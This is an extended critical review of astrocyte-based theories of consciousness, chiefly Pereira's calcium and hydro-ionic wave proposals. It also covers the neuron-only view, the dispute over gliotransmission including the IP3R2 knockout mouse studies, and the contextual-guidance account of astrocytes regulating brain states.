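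Pereira, Pereira and Furlan (2011), in *Recent Advances in Brain Physiology and Cognitive Processing*, suggested that the astrocyte network is this workspace. Calcium waves would combine patterns from separate groups of neurons and make the result available across the brain. By 2017 Pereira had instead located the workspace in the interactions between neurons and astrocytes. In this version, broadcasting is necessary for a conscious episode but not sufficient, because the information also has to become part of the calcium wave.

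Pereira, Foz and da Rocha argue that neurons can't do this alone, because nerve impulses run from point to point and have no common target where their messages could fuse. This resembles Robertson's binding argument and is open to the same reply. The comparison with a workspace has another problem. Pereira and colleagues accept that neurons can broadcast information within about a tenth of a second. The rest of the brain already has the information by the time a calcium wave forms, so the wave could add a feeling to it but isn't needed to broadcast it.

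### The two-second window

Unlike Robertson, Pereira has kept calcium waves, and their slowness is part of his theory. According to the 2017 paper, neurons form single contents, such as a shape or a sound, within a few hundred milliseconds, but a complex episode takes about two seconds to form. Someone watching golf sees the ball drop into the hole almost at once, but takes longer to grasp that the player has scored 82 and may win. The calcium wave forms during the first second and influences the neurons during the next.

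The authors give several reasons for choosing two seconds:

- Psychological studies by Ernst Pöppel put the length of the "conscious present" at two or three seconds.
- The cortex has slow electrical fluctuations of less than one cycle per second, which other researchers had already linked to consciousness.
- Pereira's co-authors recorded brain waves from 40 volunteers who heard or read a question and then reasoned about the answer. The average recording had a characteristic shape across two sections of one second each.
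- After a stimulus ends, the excitation it causes in a neuron fades within about 150 milliseconds, or 300 with feedback from other neurons. They infer that astrocytes must sustain it for the rest of the two seconds.

None of this evidence comes from measuring astrocytes. The last argument is also based on an underestimate of neurons, since some neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys keep firing for several seconds while the animal holds something in mind. Astrocytes might help sustain this firing, but that needs separate evidence. Slow signals are also not unique to astrocytes or to consciousness. *Cortex-wide BOLD fMRI activity reflects locally-recorded slow oscillation-associated calcium waves* describes slow calcium waves in groups of neurons in anaesthetised rats, accompanied by changes in brain scans across the cortex.

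The window also conflicts with another part of the theory. Pereira and his co-authors say that people become aware of a visual stimulus shortly after 300 milliseconds, but the wave takes one second to form. So the person in the earlier example would be aware of the dog before the wave formed. Either awareness doesn't need the wave, or smaller and faster astrocyte signals are enough for simple awareness and the two-second wave matters only for complex episodes. Pereira could take the second view, but he would need evidence for those faster signals.

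### From calcium to the hydro-ionic wave

Pereira has compared astrocyte calcium to a trapped-ion quantum computer since the 2000s. In such a computer, electric fields hold a row of charged atoms in a vacuum. The atoms repel one another, so a push on one makes the whole row vibrate, and engineers use this shared vibration to link them. Pereira (2025) proposes in *Epistemological implications of astroglia scientific research* that a calcium wave works similarly, with energy passing from ion to ion while the ions stay more or less in place.

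He reports the objection that this comparison fails because the computers use calcium atoms that have lost one electron, while those in cells have lost two. In response, he developed the idea of a "hydro-ionic wave", in which calcium, potassium and sodium ions vibrate together in the brain's watery tissue.

The comparison still fails if other ions are included. Lasers control a trapped calcium ion through its one remaining outer electron, which calcium ions in cells lack. Engineers also keep trapped ions cold and isolated because collisions disturb their shared motion, whereas ions in a cell constantly collide with water molecules.

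Pereira also misinterprets images of calcium waves. He writes that vibrating ions emit light that reaches both the next ion and the microscope. The light comes from a dye or engineered protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, so the images show how much free calcium each part of the cell contains. In 2017, he and his co-authors described their global wave as a pattern of vibrational energy that involves no change in calcium concentration. If so, ordinary calcium imaging can't detect it, and images of calcium waves aren't evidence for it.

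The most direct evidence for hydro-ionic waves comes from isolated chick retinas. In *The Plastic Glial-Synaptic Dynamics within the Neuropil*, de Lima and Pereira (2016) review experiments on spreading depression, a wave of intense excitation followed by inactivity that crosses grey matter and accompanies migraine aura. The wave changes the retina's transparency, so researchers can film its spread. When they replaced ordinary water with heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, the retinas soon became unexcitable. De Lima and Pereira conclude that these waves depend on the physical state of water in the tissue.

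Even if they are right, spreading depression is a poor model for conscious perception, because it disturbs perception and moves at about 3 millimetres a minute, or a tenth of a millimetre in two seconds. De Lima and Pereira also point out that the main glia of the chick retina have no gap junctions, and so reject theories that give gap junctions an important role in spreading depression. Yet in Pereira's 2025 account, gap junctions merge the small calcium waves into a large one.

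De Lima and Pereira had another reason to look beyond calcium, because mice with a disabled IP3 pathway, which releases calcium inside astrocytes, had shown no serious impairment in cognitive tasks. A wave made of several ions could be consistent with that result. But Pereira still relies on the amplitude of the calcium wave to explain valence, so the result remains a problem for him.

### Whether calcium patterns encode good and bad

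A neuron's impulses are all about the same size, so only their timing can vary. An astrocyte's calcium signals can vary in both timing and size, and Pereira suggests that the variation in size carries valence.

But neurons can distinguish good from bad without impulses of different sizes. In monkeys, some neurons in the amygdala respond differently to a picture depending on whether it predicts a drink or an unpleasant puff of air. The amplitude of astrocyte signals could equally well reflect how strong a stimulus is or how alert the animal is.

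No experiment that Pereira cites links one amplitude pattern to good feelings and another to bad ones. The 2017 paper cites work linking astrocytes to reward in rats, and to anxiety and chronic pain. These studies suggest that astrocytes affect emotion, but they don't show how, or whether astrocytes encode it. Pereira also points to changes in calcium amplitude between sleep and waking, and to a finding that general anaesthetics suppress astrocyte calcium signals in mice. Both concern the level of consciousness rather than whether a feeling is good or bad. To test for valence, researchers would have to compare pleasant and unpleasant events that arouse an animal equally, because arousal releases norepinephrine, which raises astrocyte calcium in either case.

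The idea that good feelings strengthen neuronal activity and bad ones weaken it is harder to defend. Pain tends to hold attention, and people often remember frightening events well. One of the pain studies cited in 2017 found that astrocytes in the spinal cord help to maintain chronic pain in mice, which is the opposite of weakening a bad state. Pereira, dos Santos and Barros say that Han and colleagues "definitely proved" that astrocytes reinforce or depress neurons. But the mice with human glia in Han's experiment were better even at learning to expect a foot shock, and the experiment didn't compare the effects of good and bad feelings.

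Pereira, dos Santos and Barros also ran their own memory experiment. They showed 157 undergraduates sentences relevant to their lives, such as ones about fellowships and sports, only once, and repeated others about topics such as events in distant small towns. The students remembered the relevant sentences better. The researchers attributed this to a stronger, positive calcium wave, and suggested that a negative wave might explain why the students remembered some dull sentences better after three showings than others after five. They didn't measure astrocytes, and they acknowledged that other models would fit the results. People pay more attention to what concerns them, which is enough to explain the better memory for relevant sentences.

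### Whether keeping the brain stable involves feeling

Pereira also argues from homeostasis, the process of keeping conditions stable. Astrocytes keep the brain's chemistry stable, and he suggests that this control is the biological root of sentience, the capacity to feel. He reasons partly by elimination. Neurons bring in information from the senses and send commands to muscles and glands, while astrocytes are "locked" inside the nervous system between these inputs and outputs. He asks what mental function is left for astrocytes and proposes feeling.

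The theory assumes that astrocytes have a mental function of their own. *Ionic signalling in astroglia beyond calcium* (Verkhratsky, Untiet and Rose, 2019), a review that Pereira cites for his multi-ion wave, describes astrocyte ion signals as controlling the upkeep of neurons and their surroundings. Astrocytes could do this without feeling anything, just as the kidneys presumably feel nothing when they keep the salt and water in the blood stable.

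Pereira therefore proposes that the astrocyte network receives signals about the whole body through neurons, blood and the fluid around the brain, and compares them with the neurons' information about the world. The result is a momentary feeling. This idea draws partly on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who regards feelings as a hybrid of processes in the nervous system and in the body, according to *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a 2025 review of his book of the same name. Hunger fits this description well. But much of what astrocytes regulate is local, such as the potassium around a synapse, and people don't feel that. Damasio's view also gives no particular reason to place the comparison in astrocytes, since neurons receive signals from the body too.

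Pereira assigns feeling to astrocytes because he thinks it needs a continuous, wavelike medium, which neurons probably can't provide because gaps separate them. Yet the local field potentials in his own theory are electrical fields that extend across those gaps. The requirement is also very broad, since he allows that feeling can occur, to different degrees, in any continuous waveform in nature, and says that consciousness existed as a potential in sound and in the sea before there were living things. He criticises neuronal theories because a signal returning to a group of neurons is "just another action potential" and so can't produce consciousness, but one could make the same objection to a calcium wave.

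### The fit to brain rhythms

Pereira, Foz and da Rocha also propose a formula for the brain's rhythms. They start at 1 hertz, or one cycle per second, and repeatedly apply the rule Y = 2X + 0.5. The next six values are 2.5, 5.5, 11.5, 23.5, 47.5 and 95.5 hertz, and each falls in a recognised band of brain rhythms:

| Band | Range in hertz | Pereira's series | Doubling from 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
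| Delta | below 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Theta | 4 to 7 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Alpha | 8 to 13 | 11.5 | 12 |
| Beta | 16 to 30 | 23.5 | 24 |
| Slow gamma | 25 to 50 | 47.5 | 48 |
| Fast gamma | above 90 | 95.5 | 96 |

The authors proposed this as speculation in 2017, and the fit was rough. In 2025 Pereira used the series to describe the carrier wave whose variations in amplitude would correspond to valence.

The fit explains very little. Most of the bands are about twice as high as the one before, so a series that roughly doubles each time can easily land once in each. The simpler series in the last column of the table also does this. Pereira's series, 1.5 × 2ⁿ − 0.5, is that series with 0.5 subtracted from every term. He doesn't derive the doubling or the half added at each step from anything that neurons or astrocytes do.

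The two-second wave doesn't belong to the series either, because its frequency is 0.5 hertz and the rule turns 0.5 into 1.5, not 1. Each rhythm does complete a whole number of cycles in two seconds, but so does any rhythm whose frequency is a multiple of 0.5 hertz. Pereira also calls the series "Fibonacci-like", although in a Fibonacci series each number is the sum of the previous two, and the ratio between neighbours approaches 1.62, not 2 as it does here.

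### Pereira's proposed tests

Pereira (2025) proposes testing the theory by imaging calcium patterns in living astrocytes while recording behaviour and, in patients who are awake during brain surgery, asking what they feel. Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake to avoid damaging areas needed for speech or movement. In animals, he suggests techniques such as fibre photometry, which measures light from fluorescent indicators inside the brain through a thin optical fibre. The 2017 paper predicts that such work will find statistical links between kinds of mental state and kinds of wave.

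The surgical version would be hard to carry out. Researchers would need to put a calcium indicator inside the patient's astrocytes, and the genetically encoded indicators they use in animals would require adding a gene to the patient's brain. Surgeons also expose only part of the cortex, so a brain-wide wave couldn't be observed. The exposed part is often near a tumour or the source of seizures, so its astrocytes might be abnormal.

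Pereira also doesn't specify which pattern should go with which feeling, so if researchers found no link, he could say that they had looked for the wrong pattern. A link wouldn't show that astrocytes supply the feeling, because neurons might be producing it and driving the astrocytes as well. A more informative test would be to change the astrocyte pattern and see whether the patient's feeling changed. The 2017 paper does express hope that the waves could be controlled to treat emotional disorders. Even then, researchers would have to rule out that the astrocytes had changed the feeling only by changing the activity of neurons.

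The same paper predicts that a digital machine would be conscious of the information it processes if it had living tissue that produced the right hydro-ionic waves. Testing this would first require a way to tell whether the machine was conscious.

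## The neuron-only view and the dispute over whether astrocytes signal to neurons

Robertson and Pereira both argue that neurons can't produce experience without astrocytes. Most scientists who study consciousness assume they can, and look for an explanation in neurons alone. They seldom defend this assumption, partly because research on neurons has been productive and partly because few of their instruments could detect an astrocyte signal. However, some physiologists doubt that astrocytes in a healthy adult brain release transmitters onto neurons at all, which gives these scientists a reason to leave astrocytes out.

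If these physiologists are right, both astrocyte theories face a serious problem. When someone says "I see a tomato", neurons drive the muscles of speech. If the experience occurred in astrocytes and could not affect those neurons, it would play no part in producing the words. Robertson would then have to accept that nobody has ever described an experience because they had it. Pereira's theory would be false, because he thinks feelings change what people do and remember.

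Both sides of the dispute accept that astrocytes affect neurons by clearing away potassium and glutamate. But to shape a person's report of an experience, astrocytes would have to pass neurons specific information about that experience, and gliotransmission is the most obvious way they could do so.

### Theories built on neurons

Four families of theories of consciousness get most of the attention. Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned Baars's global workspace into a theory about the brain, in which neurons with long fibres broadcast information between the frontal lobes and other areas. In Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, people see something consciously when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. Higher-order theorists think a mental state is conscious when the brain also represents itself as being in that state, and many place this representation in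 the prefrontal cortex. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a quantity that is high when the parts of a system affect one another too much to be treated as separate systems.

The main theories of consciousness, as usually stated, give astrocytes no role. In a 2022 review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, Anil Seth and Tim Bayne listed 22 theories, including one based on the brain's electromagnetic field and one based on quantum events inside neurons, but none based on glia. Christof Koch and others define a neural correlate of consciousness as the smallest set of neuronal mechanisms that is enough for a particular experience. This standard definition also excludes glia.

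The theories themselves could include astrocytes. In global workspace theory, the workspace is anything that broadcasts information in the right way, so astrocytes would belong to it if they did some of the broadcasting. Tononi's integrated information theory is more specific, requiring every part of the conscious system to both affect the rest and be affected by it. Whether it should include astrocytes therefore depends partly on their physiology. Astrocytes that only received signals from neurons would be outside the system, whereas those that also affected neurons might be inside it.

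### The evidence that neurons are enough

The strongest evidence for the neuronal view comes from experiments in which experience changes while the stimulus stays the same. When each eye is shown a different picture, people usually see one picture for a few seconds and then the other. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to report which picture they saw, then recorded from single neurons as the monkeys reported. In the earliest visual areas of the cortex, only about a fifth of the neurons changed their firing with the monkey's report. In the temporal lobe, where neurons respond to whole objects, about nine in ten did.

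Recordings from people provide similar evidence. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of patients with epilepsy to find where seizures start. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed such patients pictures so briefly that they recognised them on some trials and missed them on others. Single neurons in the temporal lobe fired strongly when a patient recognised the picture and hardly at all when the patient missed it.

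Stimulating the brain can also produce experiences. Applying current to the visual cortex makes people see flashes of light, and applying it to an area that responds to faces can make a face seem to change shape. But the current affects every cell near the electrode, including astrocytes. In 2019, James Marshel and colleagues avoided this problem by giving neurons in the visual cortex of mice a light-sensitive channel, so that a laser could make chosen neurons fire. The mice had learned to lick for stripes of one orientation but not another. When the team activated neurons that respond most to one orientation, the mice behaved as if stripes of that orientation were on the screen, even in the dark.

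These experiments show that neurons carry detailed information about what an animal perceives, and that activating the right neurons can trigger a percept. They don't show that neurons would be enough without astrocytes, because every brain studied had working astrocytes. Robertson would expect the same results, since his theory holds that neurons determine what the astrocytes experience.

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, published a test of the workspace and integrated information theories on 256 volunteers, using brain scans, magnetic sensors outside the head and electrodes inside it. Some central predictions of both theories failed. None of the three methods measures calcium in astrocytes, so the study would have missed most astrocyte activity and couldn't have found a role for astrocyte calcium.

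The neuronal view is still the simpler one. Neuronal activity already tracks what people see, often very closely, and adding an astrocyte stage explains nothing more about those results. Justifying that stage therefore requires evidence that astrocytes contribute something, starting with evidence that they signal to neurons.

### Why the early evidence was weak

By the 2000s many laboratories had reported such signals. Ken McCarthy's group at the University of North Carolina, which had helped to establish that astrocytes respond to neurons, came to distrust the methods. Agulhon, Petravicz and colleagues (2008), in *What Is the Role of Astrocyte Calcium in Neurophysiology?*, went through them one by one:

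- Poking an astrocyte with a glass electrode raises its calcium, but probably by damaging the cell.
- Drugs that activate astrocyte receptors usually activate the same receptors on neurons, so a change in the neurons might have nothing to do with astrocytes.
- Researchers can load an astrocyte with calcium or IP3 in a chemical cage and release it with a flash of light. This sends a wave from the cell body out into the branches, whereas natural signals start at particular points in the branches.

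Even with such drastic methods, only a small fraction of the stimulated astrocytes had a significant effect on neurons.

The signals that researchers took as evidence of gliotransmission have a similar problem. One is the slow inward current, an excitatory current in a neuron that many attributed to glutamate from a nearby astrocyte. *Functional Astrocyte Heterogeneity and Implications for Their Role in Shaping Neurotransmission* describes a study that found no relationship between these currents and astrocyte activity.

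McCarthy's group wanted a way to turn astrocyte signals on and off without touching neurons, and mouse genetics offered one.

### A mouse without the main calcium channel

IP3R2 knockout mice lack a working gene for the type 2 IP3 receptor, the channel through which astrocytes release most of their stored calcium. *Molecular approaches for manipulating astrocytic signaling in vivo*, a review from McCarthy's group, describes the mice as fertile and outwardly normal. Drugs that raise calcium in ordinary astrocytes produce no visible calcium signal in the cell bodies of knockout astrocytes.

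In 2010 Cendra Agulhon, Todd Fiacco and McCarthy used these mice to test whether astrocyte calcium affects synapses. They also used a second line whose astrocytes carried a receptor that the brain normally lacks, so a drug could raise calcium in astrocytes alone. In slices of hippocampus, neither removing the calcium signals nor adding to them changed long-term potentiation of synapses or ordinary transmission between neurons.

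The same year, Christian Henneberger and colleagues reported the opposite. When they filled a single astrocyte with a solution that held its calcium steady, nearby synapses no longer strengthened. Adding D-serine to the slice restored the strengthening. Synapses also failed to strengthen when the researchers blocked the astrocyte's enzyme for making D-serine, or its release of vesicles, the small packets in which cells store transmitter before releasing it.

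The two findings were hard to reconcile. If astrocytes need calcium signaling to release D-serine, and synapses need that D-serine to strengthen, a mouse without astrocyte calcium signaling should have had trouble learning.

### Testing the behaviour of knockout mice

Petravicz, Boyt and McCarthy (2014), in *Astrocyte IP3R2-dependent Ca2+ signaling is not a major modulator of neuronal pathways*, looked for such problems. The original knockout mice lack IP3R2 throughout the body, including in heart cells, and its loss outside the brain might affect behaviour. So the team bred mice that lost the receptor mainly in astrocytes. The number of astrocytes with the receptor fell by 82 percent in the hippocampus, 90 percent in the cortex and 95 percent in the substantia nigra, a midbrain region that helps to control movement.

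A mixture of three drugs that activate different astrocyte receptors produced a calcium response in 84 of 97 astrocytes in slices from control mice, but in 2 of 63 in slices from knockout mice.

The knockout mice and their unaltered littermates lived together, and the experimenters didn't know which was which during the tests. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the knockout had no effect. By convention, researchers treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

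| Test | What the mouse does | Knockouts / controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated plus maze | Chooses between walled arms and exposed ones, which anxious mice avoid | 26 / 25 | 29.9% against 32.8% of time in exposed arms, *p* = 0.22 |
| Tail suspension | Struggles or hangs still, which researchers take as a sign of despair | 14 / 15 | 39.7% against 35.2% of time still, *p* = 0.39 |
| Open field | Explores a new arena for an hour | 26 / 26 | Distance travelled, *p* = 0.43 |
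| Rotating rod | Keeps its balance as the rod speeds up | 26 / 26 | Time before falling, *p* = 0.70 |
| Acoustic startle | Flinches at a sudden noise | 26 / 25 | Size of flinch, *p* = 0.10 |
| Water maze | Learns where a platform lies hidden under water | 46 / 53 | Time to find it, *p* = 0.92 |

When the team moved the hidden platform, the knockout mice also learned its new position as quickly as the controls (*p* = 0.97). None of the tests showed a significant difference. Petravicz and colleagues concluded that astrocyte calcium, and by extension gliotransmission, is unlikely to have a major influence on the processes underlying behaviour.

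They acknowledged that the knockout mice had lacked most of these signals since early in development, so their neurons might have adapted. They thought such adaptation was unlikely across so many kinds of behaviour. They also expected more specialised tests to reveal some differences eventually, and later tests did.

The result fits less neatly with two other studies. In one, mice with weakened but not absent IP3 signalling in astrocytes searched less accurately for the missing platform, although they still learned where it had been. However, astrocyte branches in those mice had also withdrawn from synapses, along with some of their glutamate transporters. In the other, mice lacking IP3R2 throughout the body behaved differently in a swimming test of despair. The 2014 study used a different test, so the two results needn't conflict.

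### Signals that survive in the fine branches

Early studies of the knockout mice had mostly measured calcium in cell bodies and thick branches, where it is easiest to see. In 2015 Rahul Srinivasan and colleagues, in Baljit Khakh's laboratory, found the knockout's biggest weakness by using a more sensitive indicator and looking at the thin branches as well. Most of the calcium activity was in the branches, and much of it persisted in the knockout mice, both in brain slices and in living animals. This activity even increased when something startled the mice.

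Astrocytes meet synapses at their thinnest branches, and Savtchouk and Volterra (2018), in *Gliotransmission*, point to later three-dimensional imaging that attributed no more than 3 percent of an astrocyte's calcium activity to its cell body. On this reading, the earlier experiments by Agulhon and colleagues showed only that one type of calcium channel isn't needed for one type of potentiation. Another type of potentiation, which depends on the transmitter acetylcholine, does disappear in the same mice at the same synapses.

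Savtchouk and Volterra also object to the second 2010 mouse line, which had the added receptor. Activating that receptor raised calcium steadily through much of the cell for minutes, whereas natural signals are mostly brief, local and unsynchronized. A sceptic could answer that a large, steady rise should drown out the natural signals and change the synapses anyway. Savtchouk and Volterra reply that nobody has shown how far the rise reached into the fine branches.

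More recent work supports the idea that some calcium signals survive in knockout astrocytes, but also shows that the cells' fine branches do not work normally. *A spatial threshold for astrocyte calcium surge* measured the response of knockout astrocytes to 20 seconds of sensory stimulation. Activity in small domains of the cells rose from 6.0 to 9.0 percent, but the changes in the cell bodies and in the branches as a whole were not statistically significant. The 112 astrocytes measured came from only two animals. In *IP3R2-Mediated Astrocytic Ca2+ Transients Are Critical to Sustain Modulatory Effects of Locomotion*, a 2025 study of awake mice, calcium events were rarer in every part of the knockout astrocytes, including the finest branches, whether the mice were still or running.

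IP3R2 may not be the only IP3 receptor that matters in astrocytes. *Astrocytic IP3Rs* compares the IP3R2 knockout with methods that impair all three types. The knockout leaves sleep and one form of hippocampal potentiation intact, but sleep is disturbed in mice whose astrocytes break down IP3 itself, and the potentiation fails when a single astrocyte is filled with a drug that blocks every IP3 receptor. If astrocytes do use the other two types, Davila and colleagues were wrong to call IP3R2 the only functional one in these cells, though most researchers in 2013 would have said the same.

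### Faulty mice and young animals

Supporters of gliotransmission had their own mouse model, the dnSNARE mouse. SNARE proteins pull a vesicle against the cell membrane so that it releases its contents. Geneticists made the mouse's astrocytes produce a nonfunctional fragment of one of these proteins, which blocks this release. The mice showed changes in synapses and sleep, which many researchers took as evidence that astrocytes normally release transmitters.

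In 2014, however, Takumi Fujita and colleagues reported that neurons in these mice also produced the fragment. If so, the changes might come from neurons that couldn't release transmitter properly. Savtchouk and Volterra cite later studies that again found the fragment only in astrocytes. It would be unwise to rely heavily on results from these mice until the two sides agree about which cells are affected.

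Another concern was the animals' age. In much of the early work, astrocytes responded to glutamate through a receptor called mGluR5, and the slices usually came from young rodents. In 2013 Wei Sun and colleagues found that adult astrocytes have much less mGluR5 than developing ones, and that drugs acting on the receptor did not raise calcium in the cell bodies of adult astrocytes. Gliotransmission may therefore occur only while the brain is developing.

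Savtchouk and Volterra reply that Sun's team looked only at cell bodies, and that another group did get responses in adult mice with a dose 10 to 50 times lower. They also note that adult astrocytes can respond through other receptors, including those for ATP, acetylcholine and the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals. The loss of mGluR5 therefore seems to undermine the simplest picture, in which glutamate from a synapse directly triggers the astrocyte next to it, but not every version of gliotransmission.

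Fiacco and McCarthy, who argued the sceptical side in the same journal, accept that researchers can force astrocytes to release transmitters but deny that astrocytes do so to any important degree under normal conditions. They add that the methods used to force release are crude, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that some experiments failed because gliotransmission needs very delicate signals.

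### The astrocytes that release glutamate

Another objection was that astrocytes might lack the transporter that a cell needs to pack glutamate into vesicles and release it as neurons do. *Lack of Evidence for Vesicular Glutamate Transporter Expression in Mouse Astrocytes* reported that the stains used to find these transporters in astrocytes might be sticking to other things, and surveys of gene activity in large batches of astrocytes hadn't detected the transporters.

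Such surveys would miss a gene that only a few astrocytes use. De Ceglia, Ledonne and colleagues (2023), in *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS*, therefore measured gene activity in individual cells. Volterra's laboratory, which is on one side of the dispute, led the work. The team combined eight mouse hippocampus datasets and sorted the astrocytes into nine groups. One group expressed the genes for packing glutamate into vesicles and releasing it when calcium rises. The team found the same group in three human datasets.

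Then they tested whether such cells release glutamate. They blocked signalling between neurons in brain slices, fitted astrocytes with a sensor that glows when it binds glutamate, and gave them an artificial receptor that a drug could switch on. The drug raised calcium in every astrocyte they tested for it, but only nine of the 24 astrocytes with the glutamate sensor released glutamate reliably. The release came in bursts of less than a second from particular spots on the cell. When the team deleted the vesicle transporter VGLUT1 from astrocytes, only three of 23 cells responded, and weakly.

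A drug that activates one of the astrocytes' own ATP receptors had a similar effect, with glutamate release from six of 18 cells but from none of 20 cells that lacked the receptor. In the visual cortex of awake mice, acetylcholine increased glutamate release around three of 11 astrocytes.

This could explain why laboratories had disagreed for so long. If only some astrocytes release glutamate, and these cells are more common in some parts of the hippocampus than others, a team's results will depend on which cells it happens to test. It also weakens the argument from missing genes.

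Removing VGLUT1 from astrocytes had modest effects. Synapses near an astrocyte without VGLUT1 strengthened less than synapses near an unaltered one (*p* = 0.044, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). Mice whose astrocytes lacked VGLUT1 learned to fear a place where they had received shocks as well as control mice did, but a day later they showed less fear there than the controls. These mice had a hippocampal memory deficit and more drug-induced seizures, but they moved and explored normally.

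### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Few specialists now defend the original idea that every astrocyte responds to every synapse. The remaining dispute is over how much astrocytes signal to neurons and under what conditions. *The Active Astrocyte*, a recent review, lists which gliotransmitters astrocytes release, and how, among the field's unsolved problems. Neurons contain several orders of magnitude more glutamate vesicles than astrocytes do. Astrocytes are also covered in transporters that take glutamate back up, so any they release probably acts only nearby. Such a signal might adjust a few synapses, but it would be an unpromising way to convey a unified experience across the cortex.

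Some of the best recent evidence concerns other molecules and larger scales. Three papers in *Science* in 2025 reported that norepinephrine changes the activity of neurons partly by acting on astrocytes first. The 2025 study of running mice links the knockout to a similar effect. Running normally changes how neurons behave in the part of the cortex that handles touch, and the study found that this change lasts only if astrocytes have IP3R2.

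The belief that knockout mice behave normally has also weakened. *Impaired calcium signaling in astrocytes modulates autism spectrum disorder-like behaviors in mice* linked the loss of the receptor to autism-like behaviour. The most relevant result for perception comes from *Astrocyte store released calcium modulates structural synapse development and circuit output* (Imrie, Mar and colleagues, July 2026), a study of vision in mice that lacked IP3R2 from conception.

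At one week old, the knockout mice had a normal number of excitatory synapses in the top layer of the visual cortex. At two and four weeks, they had roughly a third to a half fewer than ordinary mice. The team then kept mice in the dark for four hours, turned on a light for 20 minutes and counted neurons containing c-FOS, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. Compared with staying in the dark, exposure to light raised the count in the visual cortex by about 50 percent in ordinary mice but only 20 to 30 percent in knockout mice. Counts in the dark did not differ between the two groups.

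Finally, the team showed four-week-old mice a dark circle growing overhead to mimic a diving bird. Knockout mice ran for shelter about half as often as ordinary mice, and none froze before running, as many ordinary mice did. The knockout mice could move just as well, but more of them stood up against the arena wall instead.

These mice seem to process visual input differently, but perhaps only because of how their brains developed. They had fewer synapses and simpler astrocytes, so their neurons might respond weakly to light even if astrocytes had no direct role in vision. Knocking out the receptor only in adult mice would distinguish this developmental effect from a direct role for astrocytes. The mice in the 2014 study had also lost the receptor early in life, so the results probably differ because finding a platform in a pool demands less of the visual system than reacting to a sudden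 threat.

### What the knockout shows about experience

The knockout results count most against theories that rely on large calcium waves. Astrocytes in these mice lack the big signals that fill the cell body, and norepinephrine can't trigger the usual calcium surge during arousal. Yet the mice wake up, explore, flinch at noises, avoid exposed places and use landmarks to find their way. If mice needed those waves to have conscious experience, these mice would be doing all of this without it.

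Pereira can't easily accept that consequence, even though nobody can observe a mouse's experience directly, because he thinks astrocyte signals affect behaviour by making things feel good or bad. On his view, a mouse without large signals should care less about the exposed arms of a maze or escaping from water, but the knockout mice in the 2014 study cared as much as the others. He could instead attribute feeling to the small signals in the fine branches. That would fit the data better, but he would have to give up the single large pattern that was supposed to unify experience.

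The knockout barely tests Robertson's current theory, which relies on electrical signals, because disabling a calcium channel leaves the gap junctions in place. Removing those junctions would be a better test. Petravicz and colleagues mention studies in which this altered behaviour, but closing the junctions also impairs potassium clearance, which could itself explain a change in behaviour.

Some evidence comes from people, who can say whether something is wrong. In 2014 Joakim Klar and colleagues described five members of one family with a mutation that stops IP3R2 from releasing calcium. They couldn't sweat but, according to the researchers, had no other problems. Nobody examined their astrocytes or tested their perception in detail, and people born with a slightly altered experience might never notice. Still, if the big calcium waves that depend on IP3R2 were what makes a person conscious,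 the family should have had more symptoms than an inability to sweat.

These results don't rule out a contribution from astrocytes. The knockout spares some local calcium signals and leaves the upkeep of potassium, glutamate and fuel largely unaffected. The behavioural tests could also miss an effect. A mouse could see the room less vividly and still find the platform as fast as its littermates, and groups of about 26 animals can miss small differences. The knockout does support the more limited conclusion that an animal can be awake, perceive its surroundings and act on what it has learned without the astrocyte signals that first made people think these cells might be conscious.

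## The view that astrocytes regulate brain states

Mice that lack large astrocyte calcium signals can still wake, explore and learn, which raises the question of what the signals do. Many astrocyte researchers now think the signals adjust neurons to the animal's state, such as how alert or hungry it is, or whether its efforts are working. Synapses carry messages in milliseconds, and on this view astrocytes change how neurons handle those messages over seconds or minutes.

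Neurons identify a possibly threatening sound, and astrocytes may help keep the brain watchful afterwards. For example, someone who hears footsteps behind them on a dark street recognises the sound almost at once, then stays tense for several minutes, during which every small noise seems to matter.

The idea is almost as old as the discovery of the signals. In 1992 Stephen Smith, one of Cornell-Bell's co-authors, suggested that astrocyte networks might "mediate slow modulations of neuronal function", and gave arousal, attention, mood and learning as examples. Misha Ahrens, who studies zebrafish at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, similarly suggests in The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior* that astrocytes are well placed for slow computation, such as maintaining hunger, sleep or arousal.

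### Contextual guidance

Murphy-Royal, Ching and Papouin (2022), in *Contextual guidance*, turned this idea into a general theory with three steps:

1. The animal's state changes, and a chemical that reflects the change spreads through the fluid between cells. Norepinephrine is one such "contextual trigger". Others include acetylcholine, insulin and a rise in carbon dioxide.
2. Astrocytes respond with an output that can affect neurons, which the theory calls a "contextualizer". They might release D-serine or ATP, supply more lactate, take up potassium at a different rate, or move their branches closer to synapses.
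3. The output changes how nearby neurons fire or how strongly they connect, in a way that suits the new state.

For example, when a mouse is alert, acetylcholine causes astrocytes in its hippocampus to release D-serine, which can help the mouse learn about a place while exploring it.

The theory departs from the usual account of the tripartite synapse. Murphy-Royal and colleagues doubt that astrocytes respond to ordinary activity at each of the hundreds of thousands of synapses around them, although strong or synchronised activity may have an effect. They think the important signals mostly come from outside the local circuit. This would explain why, in a study by Paukert and colleagues, walking activated astrocytes in the visual cortex of mice but light alone seldom did. Light reaches a waking animal's eyes all the time, so it doesn't indicate a change of state.

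The theory also explains astrocyte territories and gap junctions very differently than Robertson does. It suggests that territories barely overlap because neurons in an overlap might receive conflicting instructions from two astrocytes. Gap junctions join astrocytes that respond to a trigger in the same way, so that a few sensitive cells can activate the others. In the amygdala, for instance, the minority of astrocytes that have oxytocin receptors can set off a response in the wider network. On this account, astrocyte networks divide the brain into regions that adapt separately, which is nearly the opposite of Robertson's single network that unifies experience.

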